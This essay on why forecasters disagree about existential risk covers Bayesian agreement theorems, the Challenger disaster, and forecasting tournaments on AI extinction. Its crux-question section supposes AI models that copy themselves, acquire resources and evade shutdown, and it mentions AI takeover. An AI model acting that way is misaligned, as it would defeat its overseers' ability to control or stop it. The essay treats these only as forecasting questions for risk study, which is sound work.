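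In the simplest case, two people who have talked still differ on average by 40% of the difference between their groups' average priors if they can't see each other's priors, and by 33% if they can. In particular cases, hidden priors can also reduce the gap. Hidden priors have a much larger effect in a crowd. When many people each hold a small piece of the information, and their priors are hidden and unrelated, each announcement reflects almost nothing but the speaker's prior, so everyone ends up about as far apart as if nobody had learned or said anything.

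People can overcome this problem if their priors are related, so that each person can use their own prior to predict those of others. Suppose Ann barely reacts when Bob announces a high figure. Bob can infer that she expected him to have a high prior, and from this he can work out hers. Eventually they share all their information, and only the difference in priors remains. But Sethi and Yildiz note that this requires far more statistical skill than when priors are known. A panel of experts seems unlikely to manage it.

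They also consider two groups whose members know the priors of their own group but not those of the other. Here too, all the information eventually comes out. Until it does, two large, initially similar groups differ more in their beliefs than they would if everyone knew all the priors or each person knew only their own. Early rounds of talk make opinions more alike within each group and further apart between groups. Camps whose members train together, attend the same events and know the other camp mainly from its published estimates are in roughly this position.

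Sethi and Yildiz were thinking of racial differences in belief, and they cite a survey of opinions about O. J. Simpson, the former American football player whose murder trial was televised. During jury selection, 54% of white respondents and 10% of black respondents thought him guilty or probably guilty. By the end of the closing arguments the figures were 70% and 12%, and after the verdict 63% and 15%. Months of public evidence widened the gap, and learning what others thought narrowed it only a little. The model can account for some of this, but Sethi and Yildiz admit that such cases also suggest that people process information selectively to protect their existing beliefs.

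The model assumes that each person, given his own prior, thinks he can learn nothing more about the true answer from the others' priors. This is the asymmetry Hanson objects to. Sethi and Yildiz argue that it can arise naturally when people know the same history but consider different parts of it relevant. That fits the two groups in the 2023 project fairly well, since they relied on different precedents. Hanson would still ask why each person trusts his own sense of what is relevant. But explaining which parts of history one considers relevant, and why, gives an opponent much more to respond to than repeating an estimate of 20%.

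In the model, people with different priors still reach different estimates after sharing all their evidence, and how much they differ depends on how much evidence they had to share. With an unlimited supply of independent readings, each of them would learn the true number whatever their prior, even without talking to the others.

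## Why evidence about catastrophes rarely settles the dispute

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under certain conditions, people with different priors will eventually agree if they share enough evidence. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes their theorem: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". Evidence about catastrophes seldom meets the theorem's conditions, so experts with different priors cannot count on time alone to settle their disagreement.

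### How shared data bring people together

Aumann's theorem concerns people who share a prior but have seen different evidence. Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors who see the same evidence, such as an endless series of coin tosses. They proved that two such people's probabilities for the rest of the series will converge, provided that neither has ruled out anything the other thinks possible. Statisticians call this the merging of opinions. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, the condition can also hold in only one direction. If Ben allows for everything Anna thinks possible, but she has ruled out some of what he thinks possible, Anna can be sure that they will end up agreeing and Ben cannot.

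Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, use bets to show why it matters whether people have ruled out what others think possible. Suppose Anna is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and Ben is certain that the figure is 50%. Before each toss, they agree that Ben will pay Anna £9 for heads and she will pay him £11 for tails. Each expects to gain an average of £1 per toss. Over an endless series, each is certain of coming out ahead and thinks it impossible that the other will, so each has ruled out something the other is sure of. Miller and Sanchirico prove that two people can construct bets like these from any disagreement that keeps recurring without shrinking towards zero. So if neither has ruled out what the other thinks possible, their disagreement has to die away.

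Miller and Sanchirico argue that the condition is much stronger than a ban on dogmatism. Ben is certain that heads will make up half of an endless series, and no number of tosses will change his mind, even though he looks open-minded in giving the same probability to every possible run of ten tosses, or of ten thousand. They also point out that a prior for a whole series amounts to a list of opinions about what will happen next after each possible history, and the rules of probability don't require two such lists to become more alike. An expert who judges every new technology afresh will learn little about the next one from the record of earlier ones, while an expert who thinks they all carry much the same risk will learn a lot, so the two could watch the same history for centuries and still disagree about what comes next.

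Opinions can also be slow to merge. QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. Before the first toss, one gives heads a probability of 11% and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but their probabilities for one claim about the coin's long-run behaviour still differ by 23 points. They have 600 clear results from an unchanging process, and they agree about what each result means.

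Most experts on extinction leave room for each other's views, since 0.12% is not zero, though someone who thinks the risk is effectively zero may not. But they lack the endless series. Whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 is a single question with a single answer, and the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement by any particular date. It also covers only predictions of what people will observe. Experts on catastrophe want to know something they can't observe directly, such as how a machine more capable than any human would behave, and have to infer it from indirect signs. They could agree about which signs they will see next and still disagree about what the signs mean.

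### Why the gap can widen as evidence comes in

Evidence may not bring experts' estimates closer even when they agree about what it means, because it multiplies their odds by the same factor and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. For the 2023 medians of 0.12% and 20%, that ratio is about 208. The table shows what the two groups' estimates would be if both accepted evidence of a given strength. Factors above 1 raise the estimates, and factors below 1 lower them.

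| Bayes factor | Sceptics | Worried group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.0012% | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| 1/10 | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 100 | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

With a factor of 10, both groups rightly become more worried, but the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70. An onlooker might well think the debate had polarised them. The gap is widest at a factor of about 58, when the sceptics are at 6.5% and the worried group is at 93.5%.

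This is consistent with the theorem about merging. When the evidence is strong enough, both groups' probabilities get so close to 0% or 100% that the gap in percentage points disappears, although the ratio between their odds never changes. But bringing the groups within ten points of each other near 100% would take thirteen independent findings, each twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Thirteen papers about the same experiment would not be enough, because they would not be independent.

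Reassuring evidence narrows the gap in percentage points much sooner. After evidence that favours no catastrophe by a factor of 10, the groups are 2.4 percentage points apart. However, the worried group still puts the chance of catastrophe at 2.4%, which would justify a large effort to prevent it, while the sceptics put it at about 1 in 8,000.

### How little survival tells us

The most common reassuring evidence is that time has passed without a disaster. Suppose one expert thinks that an all-out nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of breaking out in any year, and another thinks the chance is 1%. The probability of getting through 80 years without such a war is

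- 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92%, if the yearly chance is 0.1%;
- 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%, if the yearly chance is 1%.

Eighty years of peace between the nuclear powers would therefore favour the lower figure by only about 2 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 67%. Evidence of 10 to 1 would require about 250 years without a war, and evidence of 100 to 1 about 500.

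Smaller risks are even harder to tell apart. Eighty years without a catastrophe are only 1.07 times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.01% as they are if it is 0.1%. The difference still matters, because over a century the chance of a catastrophe is about 1% at the lower risk and 10% at the higher.

These calculations assume that the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year. If a danger comes from a technology nobody has built yet, the years before it arrives are no evidence about the risk. Both groups in the 2023 project would have expected the twentieth century to pass without an AI catastrophe.

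Extinction is a special case because nobody observes their own extinction. Anyone who examines the record will find that humanity has survived, however lucky it was. If 1,000 safer worlds each had a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and 1,000 riskier worlds each had a 1% chance, about 923 of the safer worlds and 448 of the riskier ones would still have people after 80 years. Someone who knows only that their world is inhabited might conclude that it is about twice as likely to be a safer one as a riskier one. But they might also reason that observers in either kind of world will always find survivors, so finding them is not evidence for either. Philosophers have not settled whether a person's own existence counts as evidence in this way. The answer makes little difference here, because survival is weak evidence under the first argument and no evidence under the second.

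The problem hardly arises for catastrophes that leave most people alive. If a pandemic had killed a tenth of humanity in the past eighty years, the survivors would know about it, so the absence of such a pandemic is ordinary evidence about how likely one is. Near misses can also be evidence about extinction, because people survive to study them. But near misses help settle a dispute only if the two sides agree about what they show.

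### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers and engineers disagreed even more widely than the two groups in 2023, and in their case strong evidence did arrive. The Space Shuttle Challenger exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986 (NASA, *STS-51L Mission Profile*), and all seven people on board died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident for a presidential commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He remarked that, on management's figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

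This was the 25th Shuttle mission, according to Lethbridge, in *STS-51L Fact Sheet*, so NASA had 24 safe flights to go on before it. They barely separated the two estimates:

| | Management (1 in 100,000) | Engineers (1 in 100) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 safe flights | 99.98% | 78.6% | 1.27 for management |
| Loss on the next flight | 0.001% | 1% | 1,000 for the engineers |
| Whole record | 0.001% | 0.786% | 786 for the engineers |

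About 230 flights without an accident would have favoured management's estimate over the engineers' by a factor of 10, but one accident favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of 1,000.

A factor of 786 would convince most people, but not everyone. Someone choosing between these two figures who had thought management's ten times as likely to be right would give it a probability of only 1.3% after the accident. If he had thought it a thousand times as likely, he would still slightly prefer it, at 56%. The record also doesn't show that the engineers' figure was exactly right, since a risk of 1 in 25 would have made these results about twice as likely as a risk of 1 in 100 would.

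#### The evidence before the accident

People at NASA didn't have to wait for an accident to get evidence. The range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's two boosters, and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. With special care, engineers might get it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. (Since the Shuttle had two boosters, its own risk from them would be double the figure for one.)

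NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The two sides disagreed about which precedents were relevant, as the sceptics and the worried group in the AI project did, so counting more rockets would not have resolved the dispute.

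The technical experts also disagreed with each other. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the Shuttle's main engines, put the chance of a failure caused by the engines at 1 in 10,000. NASA engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman made a rough estimate from the engines' test history. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the failures in the first half. He guessed that at least one more unknown problem would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of such a problem was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, on top of the risk from known faults.

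This method can work for risks that are too rare to measure directly. Feynman argued that if the danger was more than tiny, flights would show troubles and near failures long before there was enough data to count disasters. Such trouble did appear on several earlier Shuttle flights, when hot gas eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters. But in a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep as the erosion, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

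Feynman thought this was backwards. Nobody had designed the rings to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong and that NASA didn't understand it. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. He compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

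Whatever the officials' motives, they had the same measurements as Feynman and drew the opposite conclusion. Evidence about other catastrophes can often support opposite conclusions too. If a false alarm nearly starts a nuclear war and an officer stops it, one expert can conclude that the safeguards work and another that they almost failed. The event then lowers the first expert's estimate of the risk and raises the second's (their Bayes factors are on opposite sides of 1), so learning about more false alarms could move their estimates further apart.

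### When people are unsure how to read the evidence

Seeing more evidence doesn't always teach people how to interpret it. Savage held that a rational person who doesn't rule out the truth will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that two rational people with even very slight doubts about how to interpret the evidence can disagree for ever.

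Here is a version of their main example. Anna and Ben want to know whether a danger is real. Anna starts at 2/3 and Ben at 1/3, and both watch the same endless series of warning tests. They agree that a positive test is a bad sign, but their exact expectations differ slightly:

| | Positive tests if the danger is real | Positive tests if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 30% |
| Ben | 72% | 28% |

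Each expert is almost certain that their own figures are right to within half a percentage point. But each also allows a one-in-a-million chance that the tests have nothing to do with the danger, in which case all percentages of positive tests are equally likely.

Suppose the share of positive tests settles at 70%. Anna expected this if the danger was real, so she becomes practically certain that it is. But 70% fits neither of Ben's figures. His only remaining explanation is that the tests are worthless, which he had thought a million-to-one chance, so he goes back to his prior of 1/3. If the share had settled at 72%, Ben would have become certain and Anna would have gone back to her prior of 2/3. At 50%, both would have gone back to their priors. In every case their probabilities end up at least 1/3 apart. Before the tests begin, each is almost sure that they will learn the truth and that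 the other won't.

Anna and Ben do agree about future tests, since both now expect 70% of them to be positive. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about this kind of agreement. It doesn't guarantee that people will agree about what produces the observations, which is usually what they want to know.

The disagreement also takes time to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the doubts are small enough, the two hold very similar views for a long middle period. A few hundred tests can't distinguish 70% from 72%, so at that stage both Anna and Ben take the results as proof of the danger. Their views diverge only when the data are precise enough for Ben to see that his assumption was slightly wrong. Experts who agree after a moderate amount of evidence may therefore disagree again when they get more.

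Losing faith in evidence that doesn't fit, as Ben does, is often sensible, even if it looks stubborn. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors who find nuclear residue at a site, which suggests a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites would seem like proof. But if the inspectors found it everywhere they looked, they would suspect their instruments or the local geology, rather than conclude that every building contained a nuclear facility.

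Small doubts about the tests do not always prevent agreement. Ben disregards the tests because he thinks a result of 70% is equally likely whether or not the danger is real. If his uncertainty had followed narrow bell curves, centered on 72% if the danger was real and 28% if it was not, he would have considered 70% vastly more likely if the danger was real, and he would have agreed with Anna. Acemoglu and colleagues find that people still reach agreement despite small doubts when they consider large surprises extremely unlikely, as a bell curve implies, but may not when the probability of a surprise falls more slowly with its size. The second case seems more realistic for catastrophic risk, because it is hard to see how anyone could rule out large surprises about a danger that has never occurred.

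The theorem assumes unlimited evidence, and experts on catastrophe have very little, so the theorem alone cannot explain why they disagree now. But it does show that more evidence may not end a dispute about how to interpret that evidence. It would help if both sides said in advance what each possible result would show.

Feynman reports that the US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade in an engine as a failure. After finding many cracks in the Shuttle's engines, NASA argued that only a completely broken blade should count, and by that definition no engine had failed. The argument had some basis, because cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them in time. But an engineer who had accepted the original rule would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same blades.

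### Whether one number hides some of the agreement

When evidence is this thin, part of the disagreement among experts may come from asking them to put everything they think into one number. Lohn (2026) recommends two further measures, belief and plausibility, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He defines belief as the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility as 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it.

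He explains belief and plausibility with the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. They know that one of the six sides has a star, so their belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. If they assume that the unseen sides are like the ones they have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility measures their ignorance, and it disappears once they have seen all six sides.

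Lohn applies this to the two groups in the 2023 project, taking their estimates as 0.1% and 25%. He divides each group's total confidence into evidence for the catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. To get a probability, he divides the evidence for by the sum of the evidence for and against. He then shows that the groups could have exactly the same belief:

| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
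|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

On these numbers, the groups would agree that there is hardly any evidence for a catastrophe, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would disagree about how strong the evidence against it is and how much they don't know. A minister who heard only 0.1% and 25% would probably assume that the groups disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

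Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants these questions. Their beliefs do seem to have differed, though, because the worried group relied on precedents it saw as real evidence for a catastrophe, while the sceptics relied on precedents they saw as real evidence against one.

One problem with the method is that the worried group's 25% in the table compares two tiny amounts of evidence and ignores the 99.8% that the group doesn't know. A person with a prior would use it to fill in that unknown part, just as he would need an opinion about the die's three unseen sides before betting on a star. Experts with different priors would fill it in differently. Asking them for belief and plausibility can show that a disagreement comes from the unknown part, but not which expert has filled it in correctly.

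The results also depend heavily on how one interprets and combines the experts' answers. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the remainder instead represents confidence that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined belief of 4.2%, and another gives 3% with a plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming, and adds that people may judge belief and plausibility less accurately than probabilities because they have had more practice with probabilities.

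Suppose the minister can pay for a programme that would prevent the catastrophe and is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1%. A range from 0.05% to 99.85% does not settle whether she should pay, but she still has to act as if the risk is either above 1%, by paying, or below it, by refusing. Price (2024) points out in *Big bang, low bar* that people who manage risks often have to use probabilities that are imprecise, contested and based on experts' impressions. There is no alternative when a choice is unavoidable, because doing nothing is also a choice. Lohn does not really dispute this, since he wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability and also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

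Price also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For AI that threatens the whole species, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude guide to the highest acceptable risk. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is 12,000 times that rate. Comparing a single flight with the rest of a century is rough, but even a much less strict standard would lead both groups to take the danger seriously. They could still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it, because the benefit each group expects from a programme depends on how large it thinks the risk is.

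## What happened when disagreeing forecasters debated at length

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested how much debate reduces disagreement when decisive evidence is decades away, first in a tournament with 169 people in 2022 and then in the 2023 project on AI. Neither debate brought the two sides close together. But the 2023 organisers also asked participants what would change their minds, and the answers are better evidence about the causes of the disagreement than the estimates are.

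### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a discussion in four stages. The organisers designed the incentives to encourage participants to forecast accurately and to write explanations that would make other people's forecasts more accurate. Such incentives work best for questions that resolve soon, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades.

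Rosenberg and colleagues give the median estimates for AI:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' odds of extinction were about 8 times the superforecasters'. Experts also thought extinction from nuclear weapons or biological threats more likely than superforecasters did, but the groups disagreed much more about AI.

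The experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future. For example, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, a small difference compared with their disagreement about extinction. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The researchers take this as a sign that participants looked for confirming evidence when embarrassing feedback was far off. A more innocent explanation is that small differences add up, so people who expect almost the same progress over three years can expect very different worlds after eighty.

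The most worried participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts for AI. The agreement theorem assumes that people know each other's estimates, but on this question some participants did not, even though the tournament was about exchanging views.

Critics thought the tournament had not given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. One participant, Damien Laird, wrote that team discussion declined over the months. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and could not absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the 2023 project partly to find out whether the critics were right.

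### Eight weeks on one question

The organisers chose eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all taken part in the tournament and put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The organisers or other participants had also noticed that they reasoned well. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended the first candidates.

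This recruitment method explains part of the gap. The two groups' odds differed by a factor of 333 at the start of the 2023 project, compared with about 8 for extinction in the tournament, though the two questions were not identical. Recruiting this way also made persuasion less likely, because the sceptics had already argued for four months in 2022 and ended with low estimates.

Participants received an hourly wage. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. The sceptics read essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them questioned specialists from organisations such as the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one member of the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes together. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in when online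 discussions became combative.

The estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed as follows:

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and the ratio of their odds fell from 333 to 208. The sceptics hardly moved as a group, since their median rose slightly while their mean fell. By the end, the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the other group almost agreed, at 2% and 2.4%.

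Much of the narrowing had causes other than the debate. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to a kind of AI takeover that would not count as a catastrophe, and another gave no reason. The sixth had come to understand better how often other species died out after humans arrived, which bears on one of the precedents in dispute. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

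Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). In their original report, they considered four possible reasons why the disagreement persisted: the two groups may not have understood each other, or they may have differed in their short-term expectations, long-term expectations or general view of the world.

### Whether the two groups understood each other

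At the end of the project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups could describe their opponents' views. The worried participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would be hard to cause, because many things would have to go wrong and some people would probably survive almost anything. They also knew that the sceptics wanted evidence and not only theory. The sceptics could explain why making AI safe might be technically hard, why progress might be fast and why competition might make companies careless.

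The match was imperfect on one important point, the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become so dangerous, even if it eventually does. Rosenberg and colleagues do not list this argument among the main points in the worried group's summaries, though a few of that group's members mentioned how long it takes to build a new technology into the economy. Timing later proved to be one of the largest differences between the groups.

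Some participants thought that their opponents had misunderstood them. Seven of the eleven sceptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. In the worried group, six were satisfied and three dissatisfied. Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that people can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength. Still, the participants had spent a long time on one question and could state the other side's case, so their disagreement did not come mainly from never having heard it.

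### Which answers would change their minds

If the groups disagreed mainly about what AI will do in the next few years, events would soon settle much of the dispute. To test this, participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four longer questions. They estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each person should consider a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

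They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far an answer would move a person's estimate on average. An answer that would change everything is worth little if it is very unlikely, and so is a likely answer that would change almost nothing. If p is someone's present estimate and p′ the estimate after a particular answer, the size of the change is

D = p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

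The value of the question is the average of D over its two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is.

In an example from the report, a woman thinks that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will start to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it did, she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it did not, she would lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.0080 for the first change and 0.0027 for the second, so the value of the question is

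0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

The most any question could be worth to her is about 0.217, the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen. Her question is worth about 2% of that maximum, which is about as good as some of the worried group's best questions.

The maximum value of information is much lower for a sceptic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% is already nearly certain of the answer, so even learning it for sure would be worth only 0.0034, compared with 0.24 for someone who puts the risk at 25%. Expressing each value as a percentage of the person's own maximum makes the two groups easier to compare.

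Participants' own best questions had a median value of 9.5% of the maximum among the sceptics and 5.3% among the worried group. For a worried participant with an estimate of 25%, a value of about 5% could come from an event with a 20% chance of happening. The estimate would fall to about 6% if the event happened and rise to 30% if it didn't. For a sceptic with an estimate of 1%, a value of 9.5% could come from an event that also had a 20% chance of happening. The estimate would rise to 3.4% if the event happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't.

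The table gives each group's median answers to five of the questions. For comparison, the sceptics' estimate is 0.1% and the worried group's is 25%. Alignment, in the second and third rows, means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, worried group | Risk if it happens, sceptics | Risk if it happens, worried group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
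| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group say alignment is solved in theory | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Tests find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |

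The most informative question for each group was whether people who currently agreed with that group would change their minds. The sceptics would multiply their estimate by ten if superforecasters became worried, but the median sceptic would not adjust theirs if the alignment researchers changed their minds. One sceptic said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he would want to know why they had changed their minds before following them.

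Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would follow their allies mainly because they would take a sharp rise in worry among people whose reasoning they trust as a sign that those people had learned something surprising. In the agreement theorem, rational people draw the same kind of inference from anyone's estimate. The participants drew it mostly from people on their own side, although the worried group would give some weight to a change among superforecasters.

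Other popular topics made no difference to the median person in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release. Sometimes this was because of how the question was worded. Both groups cared whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources whatever their goals, but a question about published demonstrations of this had no value, partly because some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

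These figures are rough. The organisers asked about self-copying AI twice in slightly different words, and the worried group's median estimate of the chance that tests would find such abilities was 40% on the ten-minute question and 25% on the hour-long one. Each group had only eleven people, so most of the ranking could be due to chance, though the worried group's highest-ranked questions stayed near the top when the researchers tested for this.

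### Which answers would bring the groups closer

An answer can move both sides without bringing them together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated each question's value of discrimination, which measures how much the answer would reduce the disagreement between two people on average. They measured disagreement by asking how much each person would gain, in a logarithmic forecasting score, by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. The sum of the two gains is

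disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

where a and b are the two estimates.

The question that was most often the best crux asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The organisers compared every sceptic with every member of the worried group, 121 pairs in all. One of the two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 pairs, compared with seven for the runner-up.

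The pair in the middle of the ranking were a sceptic and a worried participant whom the report calls Blake and Yael:

| | Chance | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Tests find the abilities | 22% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| Tests do not find them | 78% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

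The 22% is a compromise between Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. Weighted by these chances, their disagreement once the answer is known averages 0.466, a reduction of about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a reduction of 1.2 percentage points, while averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about one point.

Blake and Yael would both become more worried if the tests detected the abilities and less worried if they did not, but Yael's view would change much more in either case. The gap between them would therefore grow after a positive result and shrink after a negative one. It would shrink on average only because a negative result is more likely.

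Yael should not expect the gap to narrow. Using her own 31.5% probability of a positive result, the average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect her own estimate to move in a particular direction, and Blake's estimate barely moves. Blake thinks a positive result is less likely, so he should expect the gap to fall to 20.9 points. The predicted 5% reduction comes from combining their two forecasts about the tests, and each of them would dispute that combination.

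A positive result looks more important if we compare odds. It would lead the median sceptic to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If the worried group stayed at 25%, as its median answer suggests, the ratio between the groups' odds would fall from 333 to 33. A positive result could come at any time before the end of 2030, but a negative result, which is the most likely source of agreement, can't come until then.

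Even resolving this crux would leave many pairs as far apart as before, and a few further apart. Some worried participants said a positive result would reassure them, because it would show that tests can catch dangerous abilities early. One sceptic said it would hardly matter, since a model might barely pass the test and never harm anyone.

The question about alignment researchers was the most divisive. The median pair for it were Riley, who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, who put it at 0.0000001%. Riley would go down to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and up to 33.8% if they did not. Claire's estimate would not change either way. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates, and Claire thought 1%. Based on their combined forecast, Riley would probably become slightly more worried, and the disagreement would grow by about 10% on average.

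Most of the dispute therefore does not depend on any single event before 2030. But the researchers did not ask about combinations of events, and several alarming events together might change a sceptic's mind much more than any one of them would. They may also have missed a better question. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect any answer to change their minds, because a forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of soon raising that estimate to 1%.

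### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups were much closer on what AI might do eventually. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The groups also gave similar chances of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

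| Period | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

These figures imply that the sceptics put the chance of a bad outcome at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians of separate questions need not add up.) The worried group expected almost all of the danger to come this century, while the sceptics spread it over a millennium. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the world was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

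Several sceptics argued that powerful AI need not lead to a rapid loss of control. A few important tasks might keep needing people for a long time, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software. Companies and governments might also decide not to use powerful systems widely. The sceptics gave this last outcome a 20% chance, and the worried group gave it 4%.

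So differences in timing explain part of the disagreement, but the similarity of 30% and 40% can mislead, because two people can give a broad list of bad outcomes similar chances while fearing different things on it. When the organisers asked about AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the worried group's was 12%. For a large fall in well-being by 2100 caused by people misusing AI, the sceptics gave a 4% chance and the worried group gave 2%.

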